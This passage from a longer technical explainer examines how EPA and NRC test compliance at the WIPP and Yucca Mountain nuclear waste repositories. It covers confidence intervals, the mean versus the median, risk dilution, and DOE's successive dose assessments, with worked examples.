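Even as a statement about sampling, the confidence interval can miss rare descriptions of the site that lead to large releases. Suppose that one in 500 of the possible descriptions leads almost certainly to a release above 10 units, and the others never do. The true mean at 10 units is then 0.002, twice the limit, and the repository ought to fail. Yet 300 independent draws would contain no such description about 55% of the time. All three replicate means would then be zero, the interval would have no width, and the application would seem to show compliance with perfect confidence. Paragraph (d) doesn't prevent this, because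 it is aimed at the worst 1% of descriptions, and these make up only 0.2%.

### The results since 1998

EPA certified WIPP in May 1998 and has recertified it four times. For each assessment, the table below gives the releases at which the mean CCDF reaches each of the two legal probabilities, with 95 percent confidence limits. The figures through 2009 appear in both EPA and DOE documents, those for 2014 are DOE's, and the last two rows come from EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (2022). EPA states there that the upper confidence limits stayed under the legal limits but doesn't give their values.

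| Assessment | Release with 1 chance in 10 (limit: 1 unit) | 95% limits | Release with 1 chance in 1,000 (limit: 10 units) | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification test, 1998 decision | 0.124 | 0.123–0.137 | 0.382 | 0.281–0.436 |
| 2004 application | 0.096 | 0.081–0.110 | 0.507 | 0.278–0.552 |
| 2004 rerun | 0.088 | 0.085–0.091 | 0.601 | 0.518–0.681 |
| 2009 application | 0.100 | 0.100–0.110 | 0.720 | 0.480–0.920 |
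| 2009 rerun | 0.090 | 0.090–0.100 | 1.100 | 0.370–1.770 |
| 2014 application | 0.037 | 0.035–0.038 | 0.261 | 0.109–0.384 |
| 2019 application | 0.069 | Not printed | 0.751 | Not printed |
| EPA's changes to the 2019 application | 0.167 | Not printed | 1.766 | Not printed |

(For the 2009 rerun, EPA's own table puts the first upper limit at 0.110.)

EPA based the 1998 certification on a verification test because it had found inconsistencies in some of DOE's original parameter values and distributions. In 2004 the problems were computing errors. DOE had used the wrong sample files for the second and third replicates, so some input values were repeated when they should have been drawn anew. It had also run only 50 cases of one release model, where each replicate should have had 100, and had left out part of a release calculation. Repeated inputs weaken the confidence test because replicates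 that share inputs agree more than they should. EPA ordered a complete rerun and recertified the site in March 2006.

The 2009 rerun included the updated waste inventory that produced the outlying curve, and EPA recertified WIPP in November 2010. DOE sent its next application in March 2014, a few weeks after an accidental release contaminated the south end of the repository and stopped waste disposal for almost three years. Its calculated releases were less than half those from 2009. DOE attributed the differences to planned changes in the repository, updated parameters and refinements in how it ran the assessment. EPA recertified WIPP again in July 2017, but asked for better work on plutonium chemistry, microbes that carry radionuclides through brine, and how fast the salt closes empty rooms.

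No assessment has come near a limit. The highest mean releases in the table are a sixth of the limit at one chance in 10 and under a fifth of the limit at one chance in 1,000.

But at one chance in 1,000, all six new means, through DOE's 2019 result, fell outside the 95 percent interval in the row above. For example, the 2004 result was above the upper limit from 1998, and the 2004 rerun was above the upper limit from the first 2004 calculation. At one chance in 10, this happened five times out of six. The intervals measure only the sampling error from using 300 runs of a given model with given inputs. Between assessments, DOE and EPA changed the inputs, the models and the waste, which moved the means by more than that. No statistical error caused this pattern. Only the first 2004 calculation had faults that lay partly in the sampling itself.

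### Objections to the inputs

EPA's review of the 2019 application, which it completed in May 2022, is the clearest measure of what the interval leaves out. EPA staff replaced the inputs they disagreed with and reran DOE's computer codes.

Their most concrete objection concerned abandoned boreholes. If drillers fill a hole with one continuous plug, the model assumes that nothing escapes through it. DOE had always used data from the whole New Mexico part of the Delaware Basin, the oil and gas region around WIPP, to estimate how common such plugs are. In 2019 it switched to a smaller area where potash mining rules call for continuous plugs, and the estimated share of holes with them rose from 4% to 40%. EPA pointed out that the state often waives the requirement where there is no potash worth mining, that WIPP is in such a place, and that about 60% of the holes plugged in the smaller area since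 1988 had no continuous plug.

The other objections concerned chemistry. Errors in DOE's database made some radionuclides, including americium, appear about ten times less soluble than they should have. DOE had also based some of its microbial transport values on a single organism. It assumed that dissolved plutonium would split evenly between two chemical forms, while EPA thought conditions in the repository overwhelmingly favoured the more soluble one.

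| Change to DOE's 2019 inputs | Release with 1 chance in 10 | Release with 1 chance in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.069 | 0.751 |
| Old method for borehole plugs | 0.079 | 0.895 |
| Corrected solubilities | 0.078 | 1.186 |
| Corrected solubilities and suspended particles | 0.095 | 1.238 |
| The same, with the more soluble plutonium | 0.117 | 1.516 |
| All of the above | 0.167 | 1.766 |

Together the changes multiplied the releases by about 2.4. EPA recertified the site because even the releases in the last row are far below the limits. It told DOE to correct the inputs next time and not to use the 2019 assessment as a baseline without adjustment.

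EPA had another reason not to worry. After the 2014 accident, DOE abandoned one of the waste areas, Panel 9, before filling it. DOE had no finished design for a replacement, so it modelled Panel 9 as if it held waste and assumed that the empty tunnels nearby would stay open to flow for 10,000 years, although tunnels in salt slowly close. EPA called these assumptions physically unrealistic but accepted them because its own model with closed tunnels gave lower releases. The 2019 mean therefore combines inputs that EPA considered too favourable with others that both agencies knew were too pessimistic. It may well be a safe overestimate, but it is harder to call it the mean of what anyone believes about the site, and a 95 percent interval around it doesn't show which bias is larger.

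EPA's reply that the site passes even with the worse inputs holds because the margin is so wide. If the limit had been 0.15 units at one chance in 10, the site would have passed comfortably with DOE's inputs and failed with EPA's. The statistical test could not have shown which inputs were right. Someone has to judge the chemistry and the borehole records, and at WIPP EPA staff did so by running the model themselves.

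Outsiders have said little about the statistical requirements, and the objections that changed the numbers came from within EPA. The agency received no public comments on any part of Section 194.34 for the 2004 or 2009 applications. For the 2019 application, it counted 11 substantial comments on all subjects and said it had responded to them.

### After 2022

DOE did not file an application in 2024. In May 2023 it had asked EPA to count the five years from the date EPA last declared an application complete. EPA agreed that August, citing the time needed for experiments. EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* gives the new deadline as 26 November 2026, and at the end of September EPA was still expecting the application.

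EPA has made one relevant decision in the meantime. On 31 July 2025 it approved two replacement disposal areas, Panels 11 and 12, after finding that the repository would still meet the numerical limits, according to EPA's *WIPP News*. Radwaste Solutions' *EPA approves expanded waste storage at WIPP* (2025) reports that the agency relied on its own technical analyses as well as DOE's submission. The approval covered a design change and did not replace recertification. In August 2026 DOE issued a decision under environmental law on a proposal to excavate still more panels (*EIS-0026-S2*, 2026), which is separate from any EPA finding on compliance.

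The plutonium dispute is unresolved. EPA staff reviewed the supporting experiments at Los Alamos National Laboratory's Carlsbad office in 2024 and again in April 2025. They continued to reject data from tests with magnetite, an iron oxide, because the tests did not match the agreed description of the repository. They also rejected the earlier tests with iron metal, whose records did not meet quality standards, but did not rule out later ones. The next mean CCDF will depend partly on which of these measurements EPA accepts.

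### A different test for doses

WIPP must also meet limits on the dose to an individual and on radioactivity in groundwater, for which EPA wrote a different rule. eCFR's *§ 194.55 Results of compliance assessments*, current to June 2026, again requires random sampling, enough estimates to reach past the 99th percentile, and display of the full range. But DOE must then show with 95 percent confidence that both the mean and the median comply.

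This assessment leaves out future drilling and covers only natural conditions and past or near-future human activity, such as existing boreholes. Each realization therefore yields an estimated dose without simulating many random drilling histories.

For most repository results the mean is the stricter test, as it was for the ten invented doses. The median can be stricter when most estimates are slightly above the limit and the rest are far below it. Suppose that 60 of 100 estimates are 16 mrem and 40 are 2 mrem. The mean is 10.4, which passes, but the median is 16, which fails. Failing seems right for a site that more likely than not exceeds the limit. A median requirement in Section 194.34 would also have ruled out the repository with 299 failing curves out of 300, but not the one with 10 very bad curves, whose median is 0.01.

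The double test has made little practical difference at WIPP. EPA expects no releases from the salt unless someone drills into the waste, and in the 2019 application DOE could rely on the largest estimated dose, which was still below the figure it had calculated in 1996. If the largest estimate complies, the mean and median do too.

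## How is the Yucca Mountain dose calculated, and how can averaging over time hide a peak?

Congress chose the quantity that regulators test at Yucca Mountain, which is the dose to one person in one year and not a total release as at WIPP. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 ordered EPA to prescribe "the maximum annual effective dose equivalent to individual members of the public" for the Nevada site. (An effective dose equivalent combines the doses to different organs, with more weight on organs where radiation is likelier to cause a fatal cancer.)

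The law told EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. In its 1995 report, the Academy recommended a limit on the risk to individuals and advised against a release limit. It wanted regulators to measure compliance "at the time of peak risk, whenever it occurs", not just within 10,000 years. *Changes in Dose Performance Measures as Modeling Progressed*, a review of DOE's successive assessments by Rechard, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, reports that the Academy also warned EPA not to set separate limits for parts of the repository, since these could make the whole perform worse.

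The speed of a release matters much more under a dose limit. If 1,000 curies escape, it makes no difference under WIPP's rule whether the release takes 100 years or 5,000. Under a dose limit, the slower release gives each year's residents about one-fiftieth of the dose, although many more generations receive one. A designer can therefore comply with containers that leak slowly, and DOE can take credit for groundwater that dilutes the contamination on its way to the well. EPA had worried about this incentive to dilute when it wrote the general standard in 1985. A dose limit also requires the model to get the release rate right, which Rechard thinks indirectly pushed the project towards a very durable container.

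### One person, two limits

EPA calls the person in the calculation the reasonably maximally exposed individual. *The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Public Health and Safety Standards* (Clark 2009), a summary by an EPA official, describes someone who lives above the most contaminated part of the groundwater, has a diet and lifestyle similar to those of people in Amargosa Valley, and drinks two litres of well water a day. In DOE's 2008 assessment, this person lives about 18 kilometres from the repository. Most people who actually live nearby would receive a much lower dose.

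The dose limit is 15 mrem a year for the first 10,000 years after closure and 100 mrem a year from then until a million years. NRC added both limits to its licensing rule in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009). EPA had set the 15 mrem limit in 2001 and kept it, partly so that Yucca Mountain would offer no less protection than WIPP. EPA once estimated the risk of fatal cancer from 15 mrem at seven in a million per year, and EPA (2008) raised the estimate to 8.6 in a million without changing the limit. The 2008 conversion gives about 58 in a million per year for 100 mrem.

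EPA took longer to settle on the later limit. In 2005 it proposed 350 mrem, roughly the difference between natural background radiation in Colorado and in Amargosa Valley. It reasoned that a resident exposed to both the background and the repository would be no worse off than someone who had moved to a nearby state. It also considered 200 mrem, based on comparing Nevada's average background with that of the 32 states where it is higher. Many commenters rejected natural radiation as a yardstick for an engineered facility. Others disputed the figures, pointing out that about 90% of Amargosa Valley's residents lived in mobile homes, which affects how much radon they breathe indoors. EPA concluded that there was no agreed way to count the radon. It dropped the method and adopted 100 mrem, the limit that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for members of the public.

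The State of Nevada, in its *2005 NV comments on Proposed 40 CFR 197* (2005), had demanded a 15 mrem limit for the whole period. EPA replied that no model could reliably distinguish such small doses hundreds of thousands of years ahead. To support this, its analysts took a simplified model of the site and let just enough containers fail to produce a mean dose of 15 mrem at 10,000 years. They then ran the model to the time of the peak dose with no further failures, and the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles widened about a hundredfold. This supports EPA's claim that the later projections are less precise, but it doesn't show that the limit should be higher, because a regulator could equally respond to poor precision by requiring a wider safety margin.

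EPA suspected that the 15 mrem limit would rarely change whether a repository complied, because one that exceeded 15 mrem within 10,000 years would very probably exceed the 100 mrem limit for the later period.

### From model runs to one dose

DOE's 2008 assessment sampled 392 uncertain inputs in each of 300 realizations. Turning the results into a single dose takes three steps.

For each realization, analysts first calculate an expected annual dose, which is the dose in a given year averaged over chance events. The 2008 assessment added up the contributions from six groups of scenarios, each weighted by its probability: ordinary ageing combined with earthquake shaking, movement on a fault, a volcanic eruption, an underground intrusion of molten rock, early failure of containers, and early failure of the drip shields, the metal covers that keep water off the containers. Suppose that in one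 realization the undisturbed repository gives a dose of 0.5 mrem in the year 500,000, and there is a 1-in-50 chance that an earthquake has by then broken enough containers to add 20 mrem. The expected dose for that year is 0.5 + 20/50 = 0.9 mrem, although the actual dose would be either 0.5 or 20.5 mrem.

Next, analysts take each year separately and average the 300 expected doses. The result is a single curve of mean dose against time. Finally, they find the highest point on that curve and compare it with the limit. If $D_i(t)$ is the expected dose in year $t$ of realization $i$, the tested quantity is

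$$\max_t \left[ \frac{1}{300} \sum_{i=1}^{300} D_i(t) \right]$$

An alternative is to find each realization's own highest dose and then average those:

$$\frac{1}{300} \sum_{i=1}^{300} \max_t D_i(t)$$

Three invented runs show how far apart the two can be. Doses are in mrem a year.

| Years after closure | Run A | Run B | Run C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 180 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 400,000 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
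| 600,000 | 2 | 120 | 10 | 44 |
| 800,000 | 1 | 10 | 240 | 84 |
| Run's own peak | 180 | 120 | 240 | 180 |

The mean curve peaks at 84 mrem, so the repository passes a limit of 100 mrem. It would fail if judged by the mean of the three runs' peaks, which is 180 mrem. The peak of the mean can never exceed the mean of the peaks, because no run's dose in any year is above that run's own peak. The two are equal only if all the runs peak in the same year.

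### Which of the two does the rule limit?

The wording of the regulations leaves some doubt about which calculation applies. NRC's 2009 notice describes the test for the later period as the arithmetic mean of the projected doses, which fits either one. In its 2005 proposal, EPA wrote about the distribution of "the peak dose values from each computer modeling simulation", which suggests that analysts would first find each run's peak. But elsewhere in the proposal, it described the assessment's final product as a distribution of doses over time.

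The rest of the evidence favours the peak of the mean. In 2008 EPA noted that a "peak mean dose" might fall at any point in the million years, which makes sense only if there is one mean curve with one highest point. The Academy's phrase "the time of peak risk" also implies a single date for the whole assessment, while an average of 300 peaks in 300 different years has no date. Rechard states outright that EPA regulates the highest point of the expected dose curve and not the mean of the peaks. (Even his paper is inconsistent, since it elsewhere describes the 2001 standard as limiting the expected value of the peak dose.)

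Rechard points out that EPA could instead have limited the distribution of peak doses with a CCDF, much as it limits releases at WIPP. A CCDF of peaks gives the probability that people will at some time receive more than a given dose. However, it doesn't show when the peaks occur, and calculated peaks are sensitive to choices such as the length of the model's time steps and the number of runs.

### How uncertainty about timing lowers the dose

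Risk dilution is a fall in the calculated mean dose caused by greater uncertainty about when a release will happen. In an extreme invented case, every realization gives a dose of 200 mrem a year for 10,000 years and nothing at any other time, and the peak is equally likely to begin at any time in the million years. In any given year, about 1% of the realizations are at their peak and the rest are at zero, so the mean is about 2 mrem, far below the limit of 100. Yet the mean of the peaks is 200, and every realization exceeds the limit for 10,000 years.

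If researchers then learned more about when the containers will fail, the calculated dose would rise, although nothing about the repository had changed:

| Period in which the peak may begin (years) | Runs at their peak in a given year | Highest mean dose (mrem) | Against a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 2 | Passes |
| 200,000 | 5% | 10 | Passes |
| 100,000 | 10% | 20 | Passes |
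| 20,000 | 50% | 100 | Exactly at the limit |
| 15,000 | 67% | 133 | Fails |
| 10,000 or less | 100% | 200 | Fails |

The mean of the peaks is 200 in every row. Greater uncertainty about the size of a dose tends to raise the mean, but uncertainty about its date spreads the same doses over more years and lowers the peak of the mean dose curve. An applicant could therefore improve its result by assuming a wider range of container lifetimes, and better corrosion research could worsen the result by narrowing that range.

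The highest point of the calculated curve also depends on the number of runs. With 300 runs, about three would be at their peak in an average year, but by chance eight to ten would usually overlap in some year, putting the highest point between 5 and 7 mrem. More runs would smooth out these bumps and bring the figure down towards 2 mrem, so a small sample is conservative here because it overstates the dose.

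For a single person, 2 mrem is the right answer. Someone alive in the year 500,000 has about one chance in 100 of living during the peak, and EPA's conversion factor turns an average of 2 mrem into a risk of fatal cancer of about one in a million per year. If the purpose of the limit is to keep that individual's risk low, as the Academy recommended, averaging over dates is legitimate. But the invented repository is certain to expose some 400 generations to twice the limit, and the analysts know this when they submit the application. EPA describes the requirement as a reasonable expectation that the exposed person will not receive more than the limit. That would be hard to claim here, because the only uncertainty is which generations will be exposed.

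Dilution of contaminated groundwater lowers the dose that people receive, whereas risk dilution lowers only the calculated dose. WIPP's release limits avoid risk dilution for any release within the 10,000 years, because a curie counts the same whichever year it escapes. If the invented peak came from a fixed quantity of radioactivity, every realization would have the same total release, and the CCDF would show that total.

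According to Rechard, NRC asks DOE in its review guidance to plot the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles alongside the mean, but this wouldn't reveal the problem. In the invented case, 99% of the runs are at zero each year, so all three percentiles would be zero. The extra lines would make the repository look even safer than the mean does. A plot of the individual runs would reveal the problem, as would a CCDF of their peaks.

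NRC could also use its own judgment. EPA calls the mean the "primary indicator" of compliance, but expects NRC to examine the data, assumptions and models even when the mean is well below the limit. In 2005, discussing a peak that might come soon after 10,000 years, EPA wrote that NRC could consider the timing and trend of the doses as well as their size. A reviewer who noticed risk dilution would therefore have grounds to reject an application whose mean dose met the limit. But neither limit applies to the mean of the peaks, so the outcome would depend on how seriously the reviewer took risk dilution.

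Some other countries' rules average less over time, though not necessarily to avoid risk dilution. Switzerland requires that the dose from processes and events it can reasonably expect "at no time" exceed 10 mrem a year, and Clark names it as the only other country with a numerical limit for as long as a million years. French and Belgian regulators have proposed comparing the likely course of events with the dose limit and judging less likely ones case by case. Analysts who examine one scenario at a time can fix the date of a container failure and see the full dose that follows. Finland, as EPA described its rules in 2008, limits the dose for at least several thousand years and then switches to limits on releases similar to WIPP's. None of these approaches gives a single figure that includes the probabilities of all the scenarios, as the US mean is meant to do.

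### What DOE calculated in 2008

In DOE's licence application, the mean dose reached a local peak of 1.3 mrem a year about 80,000 years after closure. Its highest value was 2.0 mrem a year, at the end of the million-year period. That is a fiftieth of the 100 mrem limit that applies after 10,000 years, and less than a seventh of the 15 mrem limit that applies before then.

Around the 2.0 mrem peak, the 5th percentile of the runs was 0.1 mrem and the 95th was 8.3 mrem, about a twelfth of the limit. If the doses follow a lognormal distribution, these percentiles imply a median of about 0.9 mrem, less than half the mean. They also imply a mean of about 2.2 mrem, close to the one DOE calculated, so the estimate of the median is probably not far off.

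Rechard also gives the figures for the individual peaks. Their mean was 3.8 mrem and their median 2.2.

| Quantity in the 2008 assessment | Dose (mrem a year) |
|---|---|
| Highest point of the mean curve (the tested quantity) | 2.0 |
| Mean of the runs' own peaks | 3.8 |
| Median of the runs' own peaks | 2.2 |

The runs peaked at widely scattered times, from 3,250 years after closure to a million, with a median of 620,000. Even so, the peak of the year-by-year mean was lower than the mean of the runs' own peaks by a factor of only 1.9, compared with 100 in the invented case. Doses in the model must therefore stay fairly high for long periods rather than come in short bursts.

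The factor of 1.9 leaves out part of the effect, because each run's curve is already an average over chance events and when they happen. An intrusion of molten rock that could occur in any year appears in the curve as a small dose spread over many years, not as the much larger dose that would follow an actual intrusion. Taking the mean of the peaks removes only the averaging over unknown inputs, such as corrosion rates.

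The 2008 mean curve was also still rising when the calculation stopped, so the true peak may come after a million years. Some commenters had wanted EPA to allow for a longer period, and one suggested up to 10 million years. The Academy had estimated that the geology would be stable for "on the order of" a million years, and thought that projections would be of little use to regulators once it had changed. EPA refused to extend the period for that reason, and because it wanted a definite end date for licensing.

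### Why earlier estimates were so much higher

DOE's first estimates were hundreds of times higher than the one in its application.

| Assessment | Highest mean dose (mrem a year) | Years after closure |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 490 | 290,000 |
| 1998, for Congress | About 40 | 750,000 |
| 2000, for the site recommendation | 490 | 270,000 |
| 2002, for the environmental impact statement | 150 | 480,000 |
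| 2008, for the licence application | 2.0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2008, more realistic variant | 1.1 | 720,000 |

These figures are not fully comparable. The 1995 figure uses average inputs and a person 5 kilometres from the repository, while the 1998 figure leaves out earthquakes and volcanoes and places the person 20 kilometres away. EPA also cautioned in 2005 that DOE had not necessarily designed its long-range projections to demonstrate compliance, because no limit applied after 10,000 years.

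The old 10,000-year cutoff left out the highest doses in the 2000 assessment. The mean dose never exceeded 0.15 mrem during the first 40,000 years, a hundredth of the 15 mrem limit, but it later rose to 490 mrem, almost five times the 100 mrem limit that EPA adopted in 2008. The 2002 estimate of 150 mrem would also have exceeded that limit. Both assessments would have failed whether judged by the peak of the mean or the mean of the peaks, because the mean of the peaks can't be lower than the peak of the mean.

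Much of the fall between 2000 and 2002 came from removing deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In its 2000 assessment, DOE often chose unfavourable models and values, as early reactor studies had done. International peer reviewers, whom EPA quoted in its 2005 proposal, objected that mixing pessimistic assumptions with statistics did not yield a true mean. By 2002 DOE had lowered its estimate of the corrosion rate of Alloy 22, the metal that protects the waste containers, so the modelled containers generally stayed intact for at least 80,000 years. It had also replaced an upper bound on how much neptunium could dissolve with a range of values, which mattered because neptunium-237 had produced most of the 490 mrem peak.

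By 2008 the highest mean dose had fallen another 75-fold. Some of the changes since 2002 could only add to the dose, such as modelling the damage that earthquakes and falling rock do to containers. Others tended to lower it. DOE added an inner canister for commercial spent fuel, which made those containers less vulnerable to shaking, and adopted a new method of converting radioactivity in food, water and air into a dose. Rechard attributes part of the general decline to changes in the design and modelling of the container, and part to better data from tunnels inside the mountain. Ordinary corrosion contributed so little that rare events such as earthquakes and intrusions of molten rock became the main sources of dose.

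Better knowledge did not steadily narrow the spread of the results. The low doses depend heavily on the container, whose corrosion DOE has to extrapolate from short laboratory tests to hundreds of thousands of years. Rechard notes that the tests behind the 2000 corrosion model were at the limits of what instruments could measure. EPA acknowledged the large uncertainties in such extrapolation and left DOE to defend its estimates in licensing. Between 2000 and 2008, DOE's revisions lowered the calculated peak dose about 245-fold, while its margin under the limit is 50-fold. Many of those revisions replaced deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so comparing these figures overstates the chance of an equally large error in the other direction.

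NRC's staff reviewed the 2008 assessment and found that the repository would meet the requirements for the period after closure, including both dose limits. The staff did not recommend construction, because DOE had not met separate requirements on land ownership and water rights. Risk dilution from uncertain inputs could not have changed the finding on doses, since the mean of the peaks was only 3.8 mrem. A much higher corrosion rate could have changed it, and Nevada has not yet had the hearing where it could argue for one.

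## Why did EPA propose the median for Yucca Mountain in 2005 and adopt the mean in 2008?

In 2005, EPA proposed to judge Yucca Mountain's doses after 10,000 years by the median, and in 2008 it adopted the mean. At the time of the proposal, the choice looked likely to decide whether the site could get a licence. A court had just struck down the 10,000-year cutoff that kept the peak doses out of the test, so EPA had to set a limit that covered them. DOE's published estimates of those peaks were in the hundreds of mrem a year. By 2008, DOE's assessment would have met its limits whether NRC judged it by the mean or the median.

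| | First 10,000 years | 10,000 to 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 proposal | Mean or median, whichever is higher | No limit |
| 2001 rule | Mean, 15 mrem | No limit |
| 2005 proposal | Mean, 15 mrem | Median, 350 mrem |
| 2008 rule | Mean, 15 mrem | Mean, 100 mrem |

Under the 1999 proposal, a repository would have had to pass on both the mean and the median, as WIPP must for its individual dose limit. EPA dropped the median in 2001 because it had concluded that the mean would always be higher during the first 10,000 years. EPA also wrote that the mean "leans toward" the higher results without letting worst cases dominate, and that it would work for a lopsided distribution. The State of Nevada (2005) later quoted these passages back to the agency. The 2005 proposal reversed EPA's judgment only for the period after 10,000 years.

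### The case for the median

EPA argued that projections become less reliable the further they run, because the rock and the containers keep changing and analysts have to widen the ranges of values they measure today. Analysts often handle this uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values, and the effects compound when one model includes several of them. The top of the distribution then contains many runs that may be close to physically impossible, and a few of them can determine the mean. EPA therefore wanted a measure of "central tendency", meaning the middle of the results, that extreme runs at either end would not move much.

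EPA cited DOE's results to support its proposal to use the median. In some periods, when drilling or an intrusion of molten rock disrupted the repository early, the mean dose exceeded the 95th percentile of the runs. EPA did not think that a number higher than 95% of the results could fairly represent them.

EPA also quoted the international team that reviewed DOE's 2000 assessment for the Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The team called DOE's reported mean "not the true mean in a statistical sense" because DOE had mixed pessimistic assumptions with sampling. DOE had nevertheless presented the figure, without qualification, as the expected dose in the far future. The reviewers wanted DOE to acknowledge that the figure was an indicator chosen for compliance purposes, and to also report a best estimate or most probable range whenever it ran a best-estimate analysis.

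The remark is a fair criticism of DOE's inputs, but it does little to justify using the median. The reviewers said that the same mixture lay behind DOE's median and percentiles. If a pessimistic corrosion model makes every run's dose ten times too high, the mean and the median both rise tenfold. The median helps only if the pessimism inflates the dose in a minority of runs, which EPA did not show. Nevada argued that DOE should fix its model and EPA should leave the standard alone. DOE had already begun fixing the model, which largely explains why its 2002 estimate was so much lower than its 2000 estimate.

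### How a mean can exceed 95 percent of the runs

Suppose that 4% of the runs give a dose of 100 mrem and the other 96% give 0.01. The mean is

$$0.04 \times 100 + 0.96 \times 0.01 \approx 4.0 \text{ mrem}$$

More than 95% of the runs give 0.01 mrem, so the 95th percentile is 0.01 mrem, and the mean, about 4 mrem, is about 400 times as large. No run gives a dose near 4 mrem. If the 4% is the chance that molten rock reaches the tunnels, the person in the calculation will receive either 0.01 mrem or 100 mrem.

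EPA was right that 4 mrem poorly describes what will probably happen, but it is still a sensible measure of the risk. If harm is proportional to dose, a 4% chance of 100 mrem carries the same chance of cancer as a certain dose of 4 mrem. The 95th percentile would stay the same even if those 4% of runs gave a million mrem.

The mean can fall high in the distribution even when results are less sharply split. Several commenters expected the peak doses to be roughly lognormal, meaning their natural logarithms follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that curve is σ, the mean is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the median.

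On the logarithmic scale, the mean lies σ²/2, or σ/2 standard deviations, above the median. The share of runs below the mean is therefore Φ(σ/2), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve below a point z standard deviations above its centre. If the mean is three times the median, σ is 1.48 and Φ(0.74) is 0.77, so the mean is at the 77th percentile.

| 95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile | σ | Mean ÷ median | Runs below the mean | Mean when the median is 350 mrem |
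|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 69% | 580 |
| 130 | 1.48 | 3 | 77% | 1,050 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 9 | 85% | 3,200 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 50 | 92% | 17,600 |
| 50,000 | 3.29 | 224 | 95% | 78,000 |

For a lognormal distribution, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile only when it is more than 224 times the median. Opponents read the ratio off DOE's graphs as about three or four at the time of the peak dose. DOE's results can't have been lognormal in the periods EPA had in mind, and must have looked more like the 4% example, in which a rare event supplies nearly all of the dose.

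The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a group critical of the proposal, made essentially this objection. It pointed out that in the periods that mattered for the standard, before 10,000 years and after 100,000, peak doses came mainly from ordinary corrosion and groundwater flow, and the 95th percentile was several times higher than the mean, as one would expect. EPA's most striking evidence against the mean therefore came from disruptive events and had little bearing on the late peaks that EPA proposed to judge by the median.

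### Why not the geometric mean?

If the doses are lognormal, the natural centre of the distribution is the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the doses. EPA considered using it but found that doses close to zero distort it. In some runs the containers last almost the whole million years, and the model may calculate a physically meaningless dose such as 10⁻²⁰ mrem, whose logarithm is −20. No high dose could balance that, because a logarithm of +20 would mean a dose of 10²⁰ mrem.

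Suppose that 270 of 300 runs give 100 mrem and the other 30 give 10⁻²⁰ mrem. The average base-10 logarithm is (270 × 2 − 30 × 20) / 300 = −0.2, so the geometric mean is about 0.6 mrem, although 90% of the runs give 100. If the analyst treats every dose below 0.001 mrem as 0.001, the geometric mean rises to about 32 mrem. If a run gives exactly zero, its logarithm is undefined, and the analyst has to drop the run or invent a value for it. Whether the repository complies could depend on these choices.

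The median in this example is 100 however the analyst treats the tiny doses. The median also equals the geometric mean when the distribution is exactly lognormal and the arithmetic mean when it is exactly normal, so EPA did not have to guess the shape of DOE's future results. This is a sound argument for the median over the geometric mean. But David Kocher, a commenter, pointed out that the median has a similar weakness. If 51% of the runs give zero, the median is zero, even if the other 49% give very large doses.

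### What the opponents calculated

EPA's *Response to Comments* (2008) lists 17 numbered comments opposing the median and six supporting it. Several people submitted more than one comment. Five of the supporting comments came from DOE, the applicant, and the sixth came from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

Nevada's main complaint was that EPA had relaxed the standard in two ways but announced only one. Raising the limit from 15 to 350 mrem loosened it by a factor of 23. Because DOE's mean was nearly three times its median, a 350 mrem limit on the median was also equivalent to a limit of about 1,000 mrem on the mean, some 70 times looser than the limit for the first 10,000 years. Kocher thought the total relaxation might be even larger. He expected DOE's results to span at least three orders of magnitude between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would make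 the mean nine times the median and the total relaxation about 200-fold. With a span of four orders of magnitude, it would be more than 1,000-fold. Values read from DOE's graphs at the time of the peak support Nevada's smaller factor.

Kocher also had a more general objection, which doesn't depend on the exact ratio. He argued that a measure of compliance should go up when uncertainty goes up. If analysts become less sure of a corrosion rate, so that the doses spread out around the same middle value, the mean rises and the median stays put. Under a median test, an applicant pays nothing for that ignorance. EPA had argued that growing uncertainty was a reason to move to the median, and Kocher's point turns the argument around. (The mean is not perfect here either. As risk dilution shows, it falls when the uncertainty concerns the date of a release.)

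Nevada illustrated the problem with an imaginary assessment of 300 runs in which 149 killed everyone living nearby and 151 gave less than 350 mrem, so the repository would pass under the median. NRC had already explained in 2001 that it used the mean because the runs are generally treated as equally likely. Ignoring how high the upper runs go would give them less weight only because they are high.

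The mean also has a direct connection to health that the median lacks. EPA assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose. Write k for the risk per mrem, and $p_i$ for the probability of run $i$ with dose $D_i$. The overall risk to the exposed person is

$$\sum_i p_i \,(k D_i) = k \sum_i p_i D_i = k \times \text{mean dose}$$

Under the risk factor EPA adopted in 2008, a mean of 1,050 mrem corresponds to a fatal cancer risk of about 600 in a million per year, and a mean of 350 mrem to about 200 in a million. Two repositories with the same median can have very different risks, so the risk can't be calculated from the median alone. Nevada's consultant Mike Thorne said that the median had no well-defined relationship to harm, which followed from EPA's own health model. This seems to be the best argument in the dispute, because the Academy had asked for a limit on risk.

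Makhijani and Smith (2005), writing for the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research in *Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency’s Proposed Rule*, put the 95th percentile dose at about 2 rem (2,000 mrem) a year. They estimated that a woman exposed to that dose throughout her life would have about a 1 in 5 chance of getting cancer and about a 1 in 10 chance of dying from it.

The figure of 2 rem fits DOE's 2000 assessment, in which the mean reached 490 mrem. The institute also reported that the 95th percentile was more than four times the mean in DOE's 2002 results, where the mean peaked at 150 mrem, so the corresponding dose would have been somewhat above 600 mrem. The percentile is taken across runs that all calculate the dose to the same hypothetical person, so the 2 rem figure meant about a 5% chance that this person would receive at least that dose. The institute acknowledged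 this, but other opponents wrongly told EPA that the 5% of people most exposed would get 2 rem, or that the proposal allowed half the population to exceed 350 mrem.

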